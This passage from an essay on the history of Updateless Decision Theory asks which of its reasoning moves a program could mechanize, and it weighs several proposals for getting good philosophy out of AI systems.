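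The second premise has a gap too, because an agent that can rewrite its own program need not keep the rules it started with. Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem twice next week, with two predictors who are each right 99% of the time. One examined the agent yesterday, and the other will examine it tomorrow. If the agent can rewrite itself today, it will make itself take one box from tomorrow's predictor, which raises its expected winnings in that game from $11,000 to $990,000. It will still take both boxes from yesterday's predictor, because nothing it does today can affect her prediction. It expects $1,001,000 in total, compared with $22,000 if it had not rewritten itself and $1,980,000 for an agent that takes one box both times.

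The agent has therefore replaced its rule without finding fault in it. It chose the new program by the old standard and still approves of two-boxing whenever the prediction has already been made. Similarly, an agent that uses the universal prior gives no probability to worlds that no program could generate, so it will see no advantage in becoming an agent that could believe in one. A strict agent can change its rules, but only in ways those rules recommend, so the objection limits the second premise but does not refute it.

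Another objection is that a system can run on one rule and discuss another in its output. A strict utility maximizer could write an excellent essay against Bayesian updating if someone paid it to, but Dai's point was that such an essay would not persuade it. Language models fit his description poorly. Their developers train them to predict text, and that training rule does not determine which of the arguments in the text a model will later act on. The second premise holds for an agent that applies fixed rules to every choice, and it is unclear how many real systems, or people, are like that.

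If people do have an ability that the rules leave out, it needs an explanation, since foragers would not have been selected for solving problems about predictors. Dai offered three possibilities. Nearly all possible minds might be able to do philosophy, with strict utility maximizers as odd exceptions. The ability might be a side effect of selection for something else. Or people might just have been lucky. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, finds the ability's unplanned origin encouraging, because if evolution produced philosophers without selecting for philosophy, engineers who aim for it should do better. That follows under Dai's first two explanations but not if people were lucky. The history of UDT can't show which explanation is right, because all its contributors are human.

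Dai also had an intuition that the faults in these rules are objective, so that a mind unable to see them is defective. He asked how one could tell whether that intuition is correct, given that objective truths in ethics are much harder to find, if they exist. The case does little to answer this, because a two-boxer can have the same intuition and think that a mind that pays Omega is defective.

### What a program would need

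The reasoning moves behind UDT look less mysterious when one asks what a program would need to make each one separately. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would cover some of this work by assisting human philosophers rather than doing philosophy on their own. The most mundane would read a draft and suggest relevant literature. Even that would have changed the history of UDT a little, because the LessWrong group overlooked so much relevant academic work.

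The group often began by restating a problem as a program. Translating a description into code is a well-defined task, and anyone can run the result, but Newcomb's problem has two natural translations. In Slepnev's version, the agent's own code determines what is in the opaque box. In a two-boxer's version, the contents are a fixed number that the agent's code cannot affect. Both programs run without errors, but the first favours one-boxing and the second two-boxing. A machine that translated the problem would have to pick one version, which would settle the dispute without argument.

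Finding counterexamples is easier to mechanize than it may seem. In Dai's case against UDT1, two labelled copies each answer A or B, and each combination of answers pays both copies either $10 or nothing, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible games. Suppose, as before, that each copy thinks the other equally likely to give either answer, and breaks ties in favour of A. Checking all sixteen games shows that UDT1 agents get the best available result in fifteen. The exception is the game that pays only when the answers differ, which is the counterexample Dai published in February 2010.

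A computer could have found the flaw in UDT1 almost instantly, six months earlier, if someone had told it where to look, but knowing where to look was most of the insight. Somebody had to think of giving the copies different labels, and somebody had to decide that an agent fails when it earns less than the best policy would. UDT1 passes all sixteen tests if each copy only has to give the answer that looks best given its beliefs about the other. Clay and Ontiveros suggest a tool that would search more widely, by working out what follows from combining a philosopher's positions and showing her the consequences she would reject, though she would still have to judge them herself.

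Proof is the best specified of the moves. A program can check every step of the argument that two FairBots cooperate. A program can also handle informal arguments once someone has written them out as premises, and Clay and Ontiveros imagine giving such a system thousands of propositions and asking which sets are consistent. Suppose one gave it the facts of Newcomb's problem, the principle of dominance, and the principle that a rational way of choosing doesn't predictably leave its users poorer than an available alternative. It would find that the facts and the two principles can't all be true. That result is useful, but philosophers had already reached it by 1969.

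To go further, the program would need a way to weigh intuitions. Consider three verdicts that many people find attractive: cooperate with an exact copy, smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and don't take the box with the bomb in it. CDT agents defect against the copy, EDT agents give up smoking unless they can observe their craving, and FDT agents take the box with the bomb, but each theory gives the attractive verdict in the other two cases. A program that weighted the verdicts equally would rank the three theories equally. Otherwise, it would rank highest the theory that violates the verdict with the least weight.

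The program could take its weights from surveys, but non-philosophers' answers vary widely between similar experiments, and specialists and LessWrong readers would supply opposite weights. The weights could also change through reflection, but Bentham's Bulldog worries that this might only make beliefs more coherent, so that an agent with the wrong starting points stays wrong. Dai did something similar in 2002, when he changed his theory to make its agents defect in the amnesiac prisoner's dilemma. A program designed to make the smallest repair that respects the trusted verdicts would have made the same change and recorded it as a success.

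One way to break such ties is to look for a single simple rule that covers many puzzles, as the LessWrong group did. A program can compare rules by length once someone has chosen the puzzles and a language to write the rules in. The choice of language matters because a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. Similarly, the answer UDASSA gives to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on how one encodes the wakings.

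Reflective consistency is another possible tie-breaker. To test for it, the program takes a rule, a list of problems, starting probabilities and a list of rival rules, and calculates whether an agent that follows the rule would pay to switch to one of the rivals. The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, but it can't show whether failing the test is a fault, and two-boxers deny that it is.

That leaves the willingness to give up a standard that everyone takes for granted, such as updating on what one observes. The mechanical part is simple here too. Given ten assumptions, there are ten ways to drop one and 45 ways to drop two, and a program can try them all. Most of the results will be useless, so the program also needs a way to recognize the few that are not, which can take years. Dai dropped updating in 2001 because of anthropic puzzles, and the stronger reason for doing so, Nesov's problem,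 came only eight years later. A program that required a full justification immediately would have discarded the idea, but keeping every unjustified idea for eight years would mean storing a great many of them.

A formal method also faces a regress. Suppose someone writes down a method for deciding when to drop a standard, and builds an agent that strictly follows it. If the method has a fault, Dai's argument applies to this agent just as it did to the Bayesian. The agent could be allowed to revise the method, but it would choose the revisions by its present standards, like the CDT agent that rewrote itself and still took both boxes when the prediction had been made before the rewrite. People may face the same limit without having noticed, or they may do something that nobody has yet managed to describe.

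| Move | What a program can follow | What still rests on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem as a program | Write the code and run it | Which version is faithful to the problem |
| Find counterexamples | Search a defined family of cases | Which family to search, and what counts as failure |
| Prove results | Check every step | Whether the formal result bears on rationality |
| Judge intuitions | Find verdicts that conflict | Which verdict to give up |
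| Seek one rule for many puzzles | Compare the lengths of rules in a given language | The language and the list of puzzles |
| Test for reflective consistency | Calculate whether an agent would pay to switch rules | Whether failing the test is a fault |
| Give up a standard | Drop each assumption in turn | Which results are improvements |

The last column doesn't prove that machines can't do these tasks. People make such judgments without being able to state a rule for them, and a trained system might too. But then nobody would have formalized the method, and people would need some other way to decide whether to trust the system's judgment.

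### Proposals for machine philosophy

Several people have proposed ways to get good philosophy out of machines, and some of them draw on this history. A single case can refute a general claim about philosophy or show that something is possible, but it can't show how often a method works. This case is weaker still because most of the people who recount it took part in it, remember the attempts that led somewhere, and disagree with outsiders about whether it succeeded. Their dated messages show who thought what and when, but not who was right. The fairest way to use the case is to ask how each proposal would have fared on Newcomb's problem.

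Dai proposes working out what philosophy is. The explainer *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes the goal as a "white-box metaphilosophical AI", which would follow a formal method for making philosophical progress. Alternatively, an AI could learn to do philosophy from people. The old messages would make unusually good training material because they preserve mistakes as well as results. However, a system trained on LessWrong would probably learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, while one trained on philosophy journals would probably learn to take two. Its designers would therefore have to choose between these sources before the system could help them decide which answer is right.

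A comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues for formalization by comparing philosophy with mathematics and science. Set theory and logic formally describe what mathematicians do, and science has Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction based on the universal prior. Both are far from perfect, but there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". The comparison is fair, but it supports formalization less than it seems to. Scientists made progress for centuries without a formal description of their method, and Dai thought philosophical reasoning had shown the universal prior to be inadequate. A formal theory of philosophy might have similar faults, and people would presumably have to find them informally.

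In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) describes how he kept moving up a level when he got stuck. At about 25 he asked where probability theory comes from, which led him to decision theory, and at about 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, which led him to metaphilosophy. Ten years later he reported that he was not making much progress on it alone. Moving up a level had helped him once but not yet a second time, which is too little evidence to recommend or reject the strategy. He also summarized the views of four acquaintances, one of whom thought that ensuring philosophical competence in AI wouldn't be very hard and had an unpublished idea for doing it, but was too busy to discuss it.

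Dai has become more pessimistic about human ability since 2010. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) says that people are bad at philosophy and badly calibrated about how bad they are, and lists both among the human flaws that make it unsafe to build very powerful AI soon. One of his examples is the early MIRI, which he thinks assumed it was competent at philosophy. He has hope for the long run because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord, who sympathizes with much of this, replied that he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The statement does need a standard of comparison. The claim about calibration is easier to check against the record, which includes Dai's own early confidence in UDT.

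In a 2026 interview for Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Some readers of his 2023 post thought the project was misconceived. One wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that building a company would probably clear up more of his own philosophical confusions than thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and asked for examples of people who had done it. The reader replied that the natural question is instead what anybody can learn without constant feedback. He said acting in the world had clarified his own values and improved his practical decisions, but he did not name a philosophical problem that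 someone had solved this way.

The feedback that shaped UDT came mostly from objections and counterexamples, though Dai's habit of self-criticism owed something to his practical work in cryptography. Practical tests would not have decided the main question, because two-boxers already expect that one-boxers would win more money if someone ran Newcomb's problem with real boxes.

An exchange under the essay about Williamson illustrates the difficulty. One reader mentioned meeting someone who admitted that one-boxers end up richer on average and "somehow still argued for 2-boxing". Another replied that the winnings are practically part of the problem's description, so anyone surprised by such a person has misunderstood two-boxers. Some of them, he wrote, reason that if determinism is true, the history of the universe makes each choice inevitable, and since nobody can choose that history, there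 is no free choice to make. The two-boxer therefore ignores the possibility that she is perfectly predictable and uses whatever freedom she has to take the extra $1,000. A one-boxer can find a fault in this reasoning, but not by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. Many other two-boxers rely on the dominance argument.

The reader who recommended practice also suggested, more radically, that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. If there is no correct method, designers would have to choose one for their machines rather than discover it. Meacham and Dai discovered policy choice independently, which is some evidence against the idea that every method is equally good. The evidence is slight because Meacham did not endorse his own rule.

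*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* presents a more optimistic view, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. According to the essay, the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science like mathematics, that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. The essay infers that an AI that could use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, because the methods overlap. It also infers that if progress is incremental, many copies of the AI could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

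The history of UDT fits much of this. Dai, Finney, Nesov, Drescher and Slepnev each contributed a part, academics found similar rules at about the same time, and several results are ordinary mathematics. One commenter on the essay argued that physicists and mathematicians settle their definitions and proceed, while philosophers have to keep examining their concepts. The essay's author replied that scientists also use words and concepts, and that the difference is at most one of degree. The unsettled concepts are central in this case, because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing acts and about which problems are fair. Even if most of the method carries over from mathematics, the part that doesn't could be what decides between the theories.

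Another commenter on the same essay thought that formalizing philosophy requires first understanding thinking, and therefore consciousness. Bentham's Bulldog considers a related worry, that an AI might need to be conscious to answer some philosophical questions. He replies that it could pick up human intuitions from its training data, or that people could build conscious AIs for the purpose. The worry may matter for ethics, but it hardly affects the decision problems here. Dai's 2001 oracle was not sentient, and the question of what it should answer was still clear.

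Bentham's Bulldog offers the most concrete plan, in a guest post for Forethought:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
3. Those systems grade their successors, and so on.
4. Developers train several such lines of systems and trust the answers on which they converge.

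The plan depends on people and machines being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. They often can. Many people who could not have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that they are good. But Finney's 2002 argument for cooperating with a copy did not persuade Dai, who was about as well prepared to appreciate it as anyone alive. Recognizing quality is also not always easier than producing it. A chess player may need as much analysis to be certain that a move is the best one available as to find it.

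Grading for skill instead of agreement is also hard when the disagreement is deep. In the dispute over blackmail, for example, each side thinks the other's answer is irrational. Bentham's Bulldog allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning, so each side could sincerely mark down the other's best students. He claims to know that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is 1/3, but fewer than a third of the philosophers who answered in 2020 chose it. If decision theorists graded one line of systems and LessWrong readers another, both lines might improve with every generation and still give opposite answers about which boxes to take. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that skill in philosophy might not lead everyone to the same conclusions, though he thinks this is far from obvious. Fin Moorhouse, the host of Forethought's podcast, was sceptical that repeated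 self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

The same post describes a plan by Carl Shulman that relies less on judges. Developers would train many superintelligent systems with different principles of reasoning, such as putting more weight on intuitions or on simple theories. They would see which principles lead to the most accurate answers in forecasting, mathematics and physical science, where answers can be checked, and then ask the systems with those principles the questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but notes that the best ways of reasoning about checkable and uncheckable questions may differ. Overall, he gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

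The plan has a specific difficulty with Newcomb-like problems. A UDT1 agent and an ordinary Bayesian make the same predictions in cases like Dai's urn example, so they would score the same on any forecasting test of that kind. A CDT agent and an FDT agent likewise choose alike when no predictor or copy is involved. Results on checkable questions could still support some broader habit of reasoning, such as distrust of intuitions about unusual cases, and that habit might in turn support one of the theories. But someone would first have to show that a habit that helps with forecasting the weather or proving theorems also helps with decisions involving predictors, and there are no established answers to those decision problems to check it against.
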